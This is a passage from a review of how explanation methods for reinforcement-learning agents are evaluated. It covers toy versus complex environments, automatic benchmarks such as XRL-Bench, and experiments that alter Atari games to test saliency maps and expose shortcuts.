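Researchers disagree mainly about how long the field should keep relying on simple tasks. Wells and Bednarz found that the papers they reviewed either used simplistic demonstrations or did not scale up, but thought this understandable in such a young field. Gyevnar and Towers also accept toy tasks as a first step, but want researchers to move on because the field may otherwise develop methods that cannot cope with more complex behaviour.

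To encourage researchers to move beyond simple environments, Gyevnar and Towers propose "grand challenges", such as a competition, which they hope would draw attention to explanation research as AlphaGo did to reinforcement learning. But unlike a game of Go, a contest between explanations needs an agreed way to score them, and Gyevnar and Towers note that XRL has no standard benchmarks. They also illustrate their proposed measures on a small grid with farmers, soldiers and skeletons, which suggests that simple environments are convenient even for researchers who want to stop relying on them.

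Andrulis, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Domain-Level Explainability*, go further. They are interested in agents that play better than any human expert, and they list seven features that make such strategies hard to explain:

- reasoning about space and about past and future states
- working with or against others
- incomplete information
- spending resources now for an advantage much later
- learning from experience and adapting to opponents
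- long-range planning in real time against an adversary
- very large numbers of states and actions.

Their main example is Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, which has all seven features. OpenAI Five, a group of agents that competed successfully against the world's best players in 2019, could face 80,000 turns in a match and up to 170,000 possible actions at each turn. In the cliff grid, an agent has at most 50 moves and four possible actions.

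Andrulis and colleagues argue that common ways of judging explanations fail in such games. Judging an explanation by whether it lets people predict the agent assumes that they understand the problem well enough to recognise the right action. In AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, move 37 surprised players of every level. Andrulis and colleagues write that making that move predictable would be a far greater challenge than the examples other researchers had in mind. They also doubt that a simplified copy of the agent, such as a decision tree, could preserve a superhuman strategy.

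*Domain-Level Explainability* calls for domain-level explanations, which an expert in the relevant game or business could use without knowing any machine learning. These would include forecasts of future states and opponents' behaviour, answers to what-if questions, and estimates of how risky a plan is and how far to trust the forecasts. The position paper includes no experiment, but its argument shows that action prediction on a toy task cannot establish whether a method would help an expert learn from a superhuman agent.

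When an agent is superhuman, even experts cannot tell whether an explanation of its move is right. If the explanation predicts future states, a researcher can run the game forward and check whether they occur. That would test the prediction, but not the reasons the explanation gives for the move.

Simple tasks make experiments easier to control, check and run. On a small grid, a researcher can change one square and leave everything else alone. The researcher can also calculate true values, as Juozapaitis and colleagues did, or run a study with nine conditions, as Shefin and colleagues did. Hickling and colleagues add that simple games let researchers try out a method before they move to complicated simulations or the real world. This is a sensible way to filter out weak methods. If a method misidentifies an agent's reasons on a grid, where anyone can check them, there is no reason to expect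 it to do better in StarCraft II. The filter works less well for methods meant to explain long-term plans, since a gridworld agent may not have any.

Success on a simple task is harder to interpret. Hickling and colleagues warn that an explanation that works in an Atari game might not work in a game with more actions and more consequences. They see this most clearly in decision trees, which become unreadable as they grow. A tree with two levels of yes-or-no questions has at most four endings, while one with ten levels can have 1,024. They add that people readily trust an agent doing a simple task with no bearing on their own lives. High trust in a gridworld agent is therefore weak evidence of how passengers would respond to explanations from a self-driving car.

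Most people in this debate see some use for simple tasks, but they disagree about how much weight to give a good result on one. That depends on whether explanation methods keep their advantages when the environment changes, and we can't determine that from the reasons researchers give or from the survey counts.

### Where the criteria conflict

The table compares the families of environments on the main criteria. The entries are approximate because tasks within a family can differ widely.

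| Family | Quick to train agents | Exact answers available | Strategic depth | Newcomers can follow | Experienced people to recruit | Close to real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworlds | Yes | Yes, if small | Usually low | Yes | Rarely needed | No |
| Control tasks | Yes | Approximate | Low | Yes | Rarely needed | Partly |
| Atari games | Slower | No | Low to medium | Usually | Some players | No |
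| Board games | Varies | Small games | Very low to very high | Rules yes, expert play no | Many in chess and Go | No |
| Real-time strategy games | No | No | High | With difficulty | Many in StarCraft II | Partly |
| Driving simulators | Slower | No | Low to medium | Yes | Many drivers | Yes |

No family of environments does well in every column. Environments with exact answers rarely have strategic depth, because a game small enough to solve completely usually leaves little room for strategy. StarCraft II has plenty of experts, but a study that relies on them can't easily show whether an explanation helps a beginner.

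Driving simulators are easier to recruit participants for than most realistic environments, because most adults can follow traffic. The task is also close to a real use of reinforcement learning. However, nobody has exact answers to check the explanations against. Participants also have strong expectations about how a car should behave, so they may predict many of the agent's actions without an explanation, as on the cliff grid.

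The choice of measure also complicates the choice of environment. According to Gyevnar and Towers, action prediction is difficult to set up when there are very many actions, and predicting a single action reveals little when an episode lasts for thousands. Goal identification works better for long episodes, but it requires a separate reward function and trained agent for every goal. This training takes the most computation in the long games where goal identification is most needed. At the speed that Rajan and colleagues reported for an Atari game in 2019, training agents for four goals would take sixteen days of processor time.

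Some researchers reduce these conflicts by using only part of a complex game. Wu and colleagues used a battle, for example, and Saulières mentions three StarCraft II tasks that Pocius, Neal and Fern proposed in 2019 for evaluating explanations. A short battle is easier to train for and to teach than a full match, but it leaves out gathering resources, building bases and scouting. This removes much of the long-term planning that researchers value in the game. Participants in two StarCraft II studies may therefore have to follow very different things, a short battle in one and a full match in the other.

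## Benchmarks that score explanations without human participants

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and measures for comparing methods. If the measures need only a computer, researchers can test many explanation methods in many environments and see whether the same method does best in all of them.

### Benchmarks by type and by objective

Milani and colleagues found in 2022 that researchers were testing explanations on anything from toy control tasks to healthcare data. They proposed two kinds of benchmark to make the results comparable. A type-based benchmark compares explanations of one form, such as decision trees, in the same environments and with the same measures. An objective-based benchmark scores explanations of any form on a given task, using measures such as how well users can predict the system.

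For type-based benchmarks, Milani and colleagues want the form under test to be able to express the best policy, at least in simple environments such as CartPole. The best policy on the cliff grid uses three actions, but a tree with one question can choose between only two. Every method limited to such trees would fall short there, and a researcher could not tell whether the method or the form was at fault. A tree with two questions can express the best policy, so any shortfall must come from the method. This condition favours simple environments, because in many larger ones nobody knows the best policy.

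Milani and colleagues think both kinds of benchmark need human participants for a proper comparison. Other researchers have since built several that do not use participants.

### Hiding features to test an explanation

In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared methods that rate how much each feature of the state influenced an agent's choice. They trained one agent in each of six environments and recorded the agents' decisions.

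| Environment | Input | Actions | Recorded decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 features | 2 | 125,228 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 features | 4 | 219,392 |
| Flappy Bird | 12 features | 2 | 129,248 |
| Dunk City Dynasty | 520 features | 52 | 18,889 |
| Breakout | Images | 4 | 3,776 |
| Pong | Images | 6 | 4,000 |

Dunk City Dynasty is a commercial online basketball game from NetEase, where Xiong and colleagues work. Its 520 features describe the six players on the court and the overall state of the game.

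The benchmark includes seven explanation methods for the four environments with numerical features. Perturbation Saliency and SARFA alter the input and measure how the agent's output changes. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients work backwards through the network to calculate each feature's contribution. TabularLIME fits a simple model to the agent's behaviour around a single decision. Xiong and colleagues' own method, TabularSHAP, trains a collection of decision trees to imitate the agent and then explains the trees.

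Two of the scores come from hiding features, which here means replacing them with zero. For AIM, the computer hides the features that an explanation rates as most important and counts how often the agent still chooses the same action. A low score is good, because hiding important features should change the agent's mind. For AUM, it hides the features rated least important, and a high score is good. Two further scores, PGI and PGU, use small random changes instead of zeros. If f(x) is the agent's output for state x, and x′ is the same state with noise added to the important features, then

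PGI = E[|f(x) − f(x′)|],

where E is the average over the random changes. PGU is the same calculation for the unimportant features. The fifth score measures stability by dividing the relative change in the explanation by the relative change in the input and taking the largest result among similar inputs.

The masking scores are easy to work out by hand on the cliff grid, which has only two features. The agent goes up in row 1, and otherwise goes down in column 5 and right everywhere else. Suppose that one explanation rates the column as the more important feature and another rates the row. Replacing the column with zero changes the action in the four squares above the goal, where the agent now goes right, so 17 of 21 actions stay the same (0.81). Replacing the row with zero changes only the start, where the agent goes right instead of up, so 20 of 21 stay the same (0.95). The column explanation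 therefore has an AIM of 0.81 and an AUM of 0.95. The row explanation has these scores the other way round, so it loses on both. (The benchmark repeats the calculation for different numbers of hidden features and combines the results.)

Yet the agent needs both features equally. Without the column, it would reach the right-hand wall and push against it until its 50 moves ran out, for a total reward of −1.00. Without the row, it would step into the cliff, also for −1. The masking scores don't reflect this because they are based on how many actions change, regardless of the consequences. They also depend on which states the researcher includes. Xiong and colleagues use states from the agent's own play, which on the grid would be the six squares where it acts on its way to the goal. Hiding either feature changes one of those six actions, so the two explanations would score the same.

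### Rankings that change with the environment

The table gives the AUM scores for the four environments with numerical features, with each method's rank in brackets.

| Method | CartPole | Lunar Lander | Flappy Bird | Dunk City Dynasty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.960 (1) | 0.693 (1) | 0.566 (2) | 0.894 (1) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.837 (2) | 0.618 (3) | 0.511 (5=) | 0.522 (6) |
| GradientSHAP | 0.827 (3) | 0.614 (4) | 0.517 (4) | 0.523 (5) |
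| DeepSHAP | 0.740 (4) | 0.663 (2) | 0.472 (7) | 0.493 (7) |
| Perturbation Saliency | 0.574 (5) | 0.353 (7) | 0.565 (3) | 0.687 (4) |
| TabularLIME | 0.564 (6) | 0.472 (5) | 0.511 (5=) | 0.779 (2) |
| SARFA | 0.558 (7) | 0.363 (6) | 0.573 (1) | 0.709 (3) |

TabularSHAP ranks first or second in every environment, but the order of the other methods changes a great deal. The three methods that work backwards through the network take second to fourth place on CartPole and Lunar Lander, but the last three places on the basketball game Dunk City Dynasty. A researcher who tested only on the two small control tasks would recommend these three methods over SARFA, which on this measure would be wrong for Dunk City Dynasty. On AIM, the three methods rank above SARFA in every environment except Flappy Bird, but TabularLIME moves from last place on CartPole to second on Dunk City Dynasty.

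The measures also disagree within a single environment. On CartPole, TabularSHAP ranks first on both masking scores but sixth of seven on PGI. Adding noise to the features it rated important changed the agent's output less (0.452) than adding noise to the ones it rated unimportant (0.522). Xiong and colleagues attribute the disagreement to imprecision in the noise-based scores. It may also arise because TabularSHAP explains the imitating trees, not the agent's network. Its strong masking results warrant some caution because its inventors designed the benchmark. For all seven methods, they calculated every score with two ways of ordering the features and kept the better result.

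Some environments are poor tests for a particular score. In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. For six of the seven methods, hiding the features rated important left more actions unchanged than hiding those rated unimportant, the opposite of what should happen. In Pong, the AUM scores of all five methods tested on images lie between 0.148 and 0.169. Choosing at random among six actions would give 0.167, so the score cannot separate good explanations from bad ones there.

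Small environments can also hide differences in speed. All seven methods took less than 0.15 seconds to explain a decision in Lunar Lander. In Dunk City Dynasty, TabularSHAP took 0.003 seconds and TabularLIME took about 10 seconds. At those speeds, explaining all the recorded basketball decisions would take TabularSHAP about a minute and TabularLIME more than two days.

In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) found that rankings of saliency maps depend on the game. They started with a completely covered screen and uncovered the pixels that a map marked as most relevant. If the map is accurate, the agent's output should recover quickly. With a black cover, SARFA was best in Ms Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders at finding what made the chosen action better than the alternatives, but a version of LIME beat it in Breakout.

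The colour of the cover also affected the results. When Huber and colleagues used random colours instead of black, random maps beat every real method on the same measure in Frostbite and Space Invaders. Changing the colours SARFA used to make its maps restored its performance on random covers but ruined it on black ones. A covered screen is unlike anything the agent saw in training, so its response may reflect the cover more than the explanation. Using zero as the cover causes a similar problem in numerical environments. In CartPole, zeros describe an ordinary state, with the cart in the centre and the pole upright, but zero is not a valid row in the cliff grid.

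### Turning policies into readable programs

For explanations that replace the agent's network with a readable policy, the usual score is fidelity, which *ReShap* writes as

F = (1/|S|) × Σₛ 1[π_readable(s) = π_original(s)],

where |S| is the number of states tested and the bracket counts 1 if the actions match and 0 if they do not. The result depends on how varied the agent's actions are. In Flappy Bird, a policy that never flapped would match the agent in about ten states out of eleven, a fidelity of 91 per cent, and would crash almost immediately. Researchers therefore need to compare fidelity with the score for always choosing the commonest action, and to check how much reward the readable policy earns.

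A faithful copy of a policy may still be hard to read. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) tried to measure readability without human participants. They used 16 tasks: eight control tasks (including CartPole and Lunar Lander), four simulated robot tasks, and four Atari games in which the agent receives a list of objects instead of the screen image.

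In each task they began with a trained network and distilled it, training a simpler policy to copy its choices. In the most successful versions, the copy first learns from the network's play. Then the copy plays, the network supplies the action it would have taken in each state, and the copy trains again on the old and new examples together. This second stage helps because a copy that makes a mistake may reach states the network never visited. On the cliff grid, a network following the best route never visits the top row, so its play includes no examples of what to do there.

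Kohler and colleagues produced about 40,000 copies of policies in the form of linear formulas, decision trees, trees whose questions combine several features, and small neural networks. They used two measures in place of human judgement. The time a computer takes to choose one action represents the effort of working out a move by hand, and the program's size in bytes represents the effort of reading the whole policy. A large tree can be slow to read but quick to use, since each decision follows only one path through it.

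Before measurement, every policy was rewritten as plain Python code that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, policies of the same kind scored nearly the same regardless of size, because standard software runs large and small models at similar speeds. In the rewritten linear policy for Mountain Car, a control task with two features and three actions, choosing a move takes six multiplications and a comparison of three totals.

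Kohler and colleagues report that their measures lead to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies, which found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. The timing measure does favour trees over neural networks. On the size measure, however, a neural network can score better than a tree with a similar number of parameters. Kohler and colleagues see this as a strength, because Zachary Lipton had argued that a compact network can be easier to grasp than a very deep tree. But because one measure favours trees and the other can favour networks, almost any finding about people would agree with one of them. The user studies were also about models that classify data, and nobody tested whether people could follow the new programs.

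The comparison across tasks is more informative. No kind of policy offered the best balance of reward and readability on every task: a small neural network did best in Lunar Lander and a tree in Pong. The copies almost always earned as much as the original networks on the control tasks, but earned less on average on the robots and Atari games. None of them solved Seaquest, an Atari game with 180 features in this version. A study limited to control tasks could therefore conclude that readable policies perform as well as the original networks. When Kohler and colleagues trained a model to predict the readability scores of good policies from properties of the tasks, the number of features was the most useful predictor for both measures.

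Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, measure readability with two language models. One describes a program in words, the other tries to rebuild the program from that description, and the score is the similarity between the original and the rebuilt program. To check the measure, they deliberately obscured some programs and found that the scores fell in line with the expected loss of readability. This method is closer to reading than timing a processor is, but a language model may follow code that most people cannot.

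### CausalXRL and a small strategy game

*CausalXRL* tests a causal explanation method on tasks of increasing size, ending with MicroRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game for research. The game has two players, workers and three types of fighting unit, and is usually played on a board of 16 by 16 squares. Both players see the whole board, unlike in StarCraft II. Each square has 27 features, or 6,912 for a board of that size, so the method relies on a much shorter list of strategic features, such as the number of heavy units on each side.

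The researchers score an explanation by using the causal model to predict the agent's next action. Each feature the model identifies as a cause of the action produces its own prediction, and stronger causes get more weight. The table compares the accuracy of these predictions with that of a linear model and a decision tree, which predict the action directly from the features.

| Environment | Features | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | CausalXRL's lead over the tree |
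|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | −2.7 points |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 3.6 points |
| Pong Duel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 1.9 points |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 5.7 points |

The paper calls the method competitive on the two simple tasks and reports substantially larger gains on the two complex ones. The accuracy figures support this only for MicroRTS, because the lead in Lunar Lander, a simple task, is nearly twice the lead in Pong Duel, a complex one. The lead in F1-score, which balances missed actions against false predictions, is 1.9 points in Lunar Lander, 2.3 in Pong Duel and 3.7 in MicroRTS. This order matches the paper's description, but the gap between Lunar Lander and Pong Duel is small, and the paper gives no margins of error for the results.

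A ceiling effect may explain part of the pattern. In CartPole, other methods can beat the decision tree by at most 5.9 points, compared with 19.7 in MicroRTS. The gap between the best and worst methods is also smaller in CartPole, at 5.6 points compared with 10.7. But a ceiling would only make CausalXRL and the tree score alike, and in CartPole CausalXRL makes nearly 50% more errors than the tree. A simple tree seems to suit the CartPole agent better. An easy task can therefore reverse a ranking as well as narrow the differences between scores. Someone who tested only on CartPole would have rejected CausalXRL, which did best on MicroRTS.

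The researchers also showed the explanations to eight experienced strategy game players and asked them to predict what would happen a few steps later in MicroRTS. Participants answered correctly in 8 of 8 cases with the causal model, and in 4 of 8 when they instead had SHAP values and could look back at earlier states. This result favors the causal model, as the accuracy scores do, but the sample is small and covers only one of the four environments, so it cannot show whether the machine ranking also holds for people in the other three.

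### Language models in place of participants

In some newer benchmarks, a language model takes the place of the human participant. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) uses three agents trained in the survival game Crafter. One seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. A language model reads an explanation of an agent's behaviour and predicts what the agent would do in five altered situations, and the benchmark then runs the agent to check the predictions. The predictions were correct 46 per cent of the time with explanations from the paper's own method, which tests each claim on the agent before including it, and 20 per cent of the time with explanations from the best alternative.

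The same researchers found that a familiar task can undermine this kind of test. They applied it to programs that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending from well-known datasets, where random guessing would score 50 per cent. A language model that explained these programs without examining them scored 74 per cent, higher than any method that did examine them. It apparently knew enough about diabetes and credit to guess what a sensible program would predict. When Kim and colleagues removed each program's most important feature and retrained it, the uninformed explanations scored lower than those from their own method. In Crafter, uninformed explanations had scored only 14 per cent, because general knowledge of the game does not reveal which of the three agents is playing. An environment that supports several different agents therefore gives a better test than one with a single obvious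 way to behave.

Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose an objective-based benchmark in which a language model has to repair a faulty agent. The repair score is

(P_repaired − P_broken) / (P_clean − P_broken),

where P is the agent's performance in each condition, and results outside the range from 0 to 1 count as 0 or 1. Suppose a broken agent earns 2 points, a sound one 10 and the repaired one 8. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75. The language model also attempts each repair without an explanation, and only the improvement over that attempt counts in the method's favour.

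The planned environments are a six-by-six treasure grid, a data centre's cooling system and a network of traffic lights. The last two have an advantage over most games because engineers have to repair such controllers in practice. Rachum and colleagues have published the design but no results. They expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that is not the cause.

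### Machine scores and human understanding

Machine scoring has practical advantages. Kohler and colleagues could not have asked people to read 40,000 programs, and anyone with the saved agents and data can repeat a computer's measurements. Xiong and colleagues add that testers with different levels of skill may reach different conclusions about the same explanation. They also worry that people prefer simple, persuasive explanations, so a study that relies on human opinion may reward a method for being convincing instead of accurate. This objection is strongest against ratings and weaker against action prediction, where a persuasive but false explanation should lead to wrong answers.

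A good machine score, however, does not show that anyone understands the explanation. A list of 520 correctly ranked features could score very well on AIM and AUM and still be useless to a basketball player. Most of the direct evidence on whether machine scores predict human results comes from outside reinforcement learning, and it is discouraging. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed people maps of the image regions that had influenced a classifier. Automatic scores for the maps correlated poorly with how well the people and the classifier performed together.

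More recently, Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, had 167 people rate 85 counterfactual explanations and compared the ratings with seven automatic scores. Across all the explanations, only one score correlated significantly with rated overall quality, and the correlation was weak (r = 0.31). The correlations also varied by subject. Several were negative for explanations about mushrooms, most were positive for obesity, and none was significant for heart disease. This suggests that a score validated in one setting needs checking again in another. Because the study collected ratings, it does not show whether the automatic scores would predict understanding any better.

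Machine scores are useful for rejecting bad explanations. If hiding the supposedly decisive features doesn't change an agent's choices, and the test is sound in that environment, the explanation is probably wrong, even if people like it. Rachum and colleagues intend to use their benchmark only to filter out bad explanations until they have compared its scores with the judgements of about a dozen human programmers.

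Such comparisons are hardest to make in the environments where they would be most useful. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports fidelity for every environment it uses, but its human study covers only Ms Pac-Man and a single decision tree. The study had 30 participants trained in reinforcement learning, and the researchers limited its scope to reduce participants' mental effort.

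## Experiments that alter the game to test an explanation

Researchers who can edit the game can test an explanation by moving an object or changing a rule and letting the agent play on. A deliberate change like this, made to see whether the agent or its explanation responds as predicted, is called an intervention. Covering part of the screen also tests an explanation, but with images the game could never produce.

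Most explanations imply a prediction, so an intervention can prove them wrong. Suppose someone says the agent on the cliff grid goes up from the start because it detects the cliff to its right. If so, it should go right once the cliff is gone. A researcher can replace the three cliff squares with ordinary ones and run the agent again. An agent that receives only its row and column will still go up, because its input hasn't changed. The explanation is therefore false, even though it fits every move the agent makes on the original grid.

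### Opening up Atari games

For years, researchers could not easily make such changes in the games they used most. They ran Atari games on an emulator, a program that imitates the original console. *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018) describes these games as black boxes. The emulator provides the screen image or 1,024 bits of console memory, but does not label the ball, the bricks or the enemies. The source code is not public, so a researcher who wanted to move one brick first had to work out which bits described it.

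Foley and colleagues wrote their own versions of the games instead. Their collection, Toybox, began with Breakout, Space Invaders and a maze game called Amidar. A researcher can pause a game at any moment, export its state in readable form, edit it and resume play. The researcher can also change some of the rules, such as how the enemies move.

Agents might behave differently in a copy of a game than in the original. In a second paper, *TOYBOX*, Tosch, Clary and colleagues (2019) trained agents with three algorithms, ten times each, and found broadly similar scores and rankings in both versions. Space Invaders was harder to compare because Toybox includes only its first level.

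That game also turned out to be a poor test. Tosch and colleagues removed two of the three shields to see whether an agent would shelter more under the remaining one. The agent kept to its usual places, even with no shields. They called their version of the game fairly uninteresting because random actions could score fairly well. An agent has little reason to learn about shields in such a game, so there is little learned behavior for an explanation to describe correctly.

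### Untested claims about saliency maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used Toybox to test saliency maps. They first reviewed a set of 90 papers and found 11 that drew conclusions about agents from saliency maps, making 46 claims in total. All 46 treated the bright areas as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also offered an explanation of its behaviour. Only three claims had any further experimental support, which for one of them was just more maps from extra runs of the game.

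The other two came from researchers who changed what the agent saw. In one case, they suspected that a Ms Pac-Man agent was memorising its route, so they added a pellet next to a path it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet and carried on as before.

Some of the remaining claims were impossible to test. One was that a Seaquest agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation could count against that. Atrey and colleagues recommend that researchers state which objects are salient, what the agent has supposedly learned to recognise, and what behaviour should result.

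### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Clearing a whole column opens a tunnel, and a ball that gets through it can bounce around above the wall and destroy many bricks quickly. The idea that agents learn to dig tunnels on purpose is one of the best-known explanations of agent behaviour. Atrey and colleagues tested it as follows:

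1. They took a frame with a tunnel in the bricks. The saliency map was bright around the tunnel, which suggested that the agent was aiming there.
2. They stated the hypothesis in full: the agent has learned to recognise a partly finished tunnel and moves the paddle to send the ball towards it.
3. They predicted that if the tunnel moved sideways, the bright area would move with it and stay about as bright.
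4. They shifted the bricks left and right by various distances. In other versions they reflected the brick pattern, either alone or together with the ball and the paddle.
5. They made new maps and measured the average brightness in a box around the tunnel.

The bright area did not follow the tunnel as predicted. It faded when the bricks moved left and brightened when they moved right. Reflecting the ball, paddle and bricks together preserved their relative positions, but the pattern still changed. The brightness therefore depended heavily on the tunnel's position on the screen.

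This result concerns only the map, and an agent could in principle aim at tunnels even as its map changed. Foley and colleagues had tested the behaviour itself. For every brick, they set up a wall in which the rest of that brick's column was already gone, so that one hit would open a tunnel. An agent that aims at tunnels should hit the last brick quickly wherever it is, but the median time ranged from 17 to 400 steps. An agent trained for 50 million steps tended to send the ball to the centre column, and one trained for 10 million tended to send it to the right. Foley and colleagues called the tunnel hypothesis "completely unsupported".

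The two experiments used agents trained with different algorithms, so neither directly confirms the other, but together they make it unlikely that tunnel digging is a general strategy of Breakout agents. Foley and colleagues found much stronger support for another of their hypotheses. They launched the ball at 72 different angles, and the agents handled nearly all of them, including angles they may never have seen in training.

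### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man, the player has to travel along every passage in a maze without touching an enemy. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency map as the player's figure. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to decide where to go next. They changed the displayed number in four ways and recorded how the agent's reward and the brightness of the score differed from those in an unaltered game. If the map reflected how the agent used the score, the two differences should be closely related.

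| Change to the displayed score | Correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency |
|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 |
| Counts down from 3,000 | 0.119 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 |

These figures are for maps made by hiding whole objects. Even the highest correlation accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The maps correctly showed that the score affected the agent, since altering the score harmed the agent's play. But they looked much the same whether the harm was large or small, so a viewer could not have learned from them how the agent used the score.

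The third experiment shows the risk of relying on observation alone. Enemies near the player seemed brighter on the maps, which suggested that the agent had learned to look out for them. In a recorded game, maps made by blurring the image gave this idea some support. All five enemies were slightly brighter when nearer, with correlations between distance and brightness of −0.19 to −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. With the object maps, they were all within 0.07 of zero.

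Tosch and colleagues found a likely reason why distance mattered so little. Amidar's enemies travel in fixed loops, so an agent can memorise where they will be. When the researchers made the enemies wander at random or chase the player, an agent at first survived surprisingly well, even with enemies starting close by, because it used the jump button, which lets the player pass an enemy. Without the button, it did about as well as before against the usual loops but died quickly against any other movement. In the normal game, an observer would have thought it was avoiding enemies.

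Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test in other ways. Their tests cover two games and one training method, which they chose arbitrarily.

### A shortcut in Pong

An agent takes a shortcut when it relies on an accidental regularity in its training environment. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes one in Pong, a tennis-like game with two paddles and a ball. The paper's agents list the objects on the screen, calculate relations such as the distance between two objects, and choose an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the vertical positions of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the built-in opponent follows the ball so closely that the correlation between their vertical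 positions is above 0.99.

With a correlation that high, it is hard to tell from ordinary play which of the two an agent is following. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Their own agents and ordinary neural network agents both fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps of the network agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like a sensible way to play Pong. The researchers then removed the opponent from their own agents' input, and after training, these agents could play both versions.

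The altered games came from *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024), which overwrites parts of the console's memory while a game runs instead of rebuilding the game. Finding the right memory cell to change takes some investigation. In Pong, for example, two cells hold the opponent's height, but changing one of them has no effect because the game immediately overwrites it. To create a "lazy" opponent that stands still after returning the ball, HackAtari tracks the ball and keeps restoring the opponent's old position until the agent hits the ball back.

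The table shows average scores for several changes to the game. The agents in the first two columns trained only on the original game. Each human score is an average across at least three people who had practised the original.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Agent, altered | Agent trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
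| Freeway, cars in one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Freeway, cars at equal speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Boxing, one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Ms Pac-Man, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

The third column of scores, from agents trained on the altered games, is an important control. An agent trained against the lazy opponent scores 18.1, so the altered Pong is playable and the original agent's fall to −12.6 must come from what it learned. The Kangaroo result is weaker evidence. Agents trained on the safe version also scored 0, so the learning method may be unable to learn that version, regardless of what the original agent relied on.

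In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024) distill an agent's network into a program and let an expert rewrite any faulty rule in it, which changes the agent instead of the game.

### Making games easier

If an agent does badly in a harder game, the added difficulty may be the cause. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore concentrated on changes that make games easier or leave their difficulty about the same. In one, the cars in Freeway stand still while the player's chicken crosses the road. By then HackAtari had grown from 50 variations to more than 224.

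About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. Human scores rose clearly in 13 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell more in Ms Pac-Man, where the maze had changed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the Ms Pac-Man players were tired or had learned a safe route that no longer existed. The agents mostly did much worse in the altered games. IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary network agents, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15 games. The agents with decision trees were more robust, losing less than 30 per cent in nine games.

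These results show that good scores in an Atari game are weak evidence that an agent plays it for the reasons a person would. They reveal less about the agents' actual reasons. An agent that has only seen moving cars may fail with stationary ones because it relied on some shortcut, or because the scene is unfamiliar and its network responds unpredictably. The Pong experiment is stronger because the researchers already had an explanation that predicted which change would make the agent fail.

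The first sign of the shortcut in Pong came from reading a decision tree, which partly contradicts Blüml and colleagues' argument that altering the environment is the only way to expose shortcuts explicitly. Altering the game then confirmed that the ordinary networks, which nobody could read in the same way, also depended on the opponent.

### Training on more levels

Researchers can also vary the environment before training and see whether the resulting agent is easier to explain. CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs past enemies, saws and lava to a coin at the end of the level. A program generates the levels, so a researcher can change how many the agent trains on without changing the rules. CoinRun later became part of Procgen, a collection of games with generated levels. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues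 (2019) gave every Procgen game an easy and a hard setting. They believe that more than 99 per cent of the levels can be completed.

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) trained agents on between 100 and 100,000 CoinRun levels. They extracted eight features from a middle layer of each agent's network. A feature is a pattern of activity that might respond to a particular kind of object. Two researchers judged whether each feature consistently picked out the same objects and affected the agent's predictions in a sensible way. The table shows their judgements, averaged over both researchers and over two agents for each number of levels.

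| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

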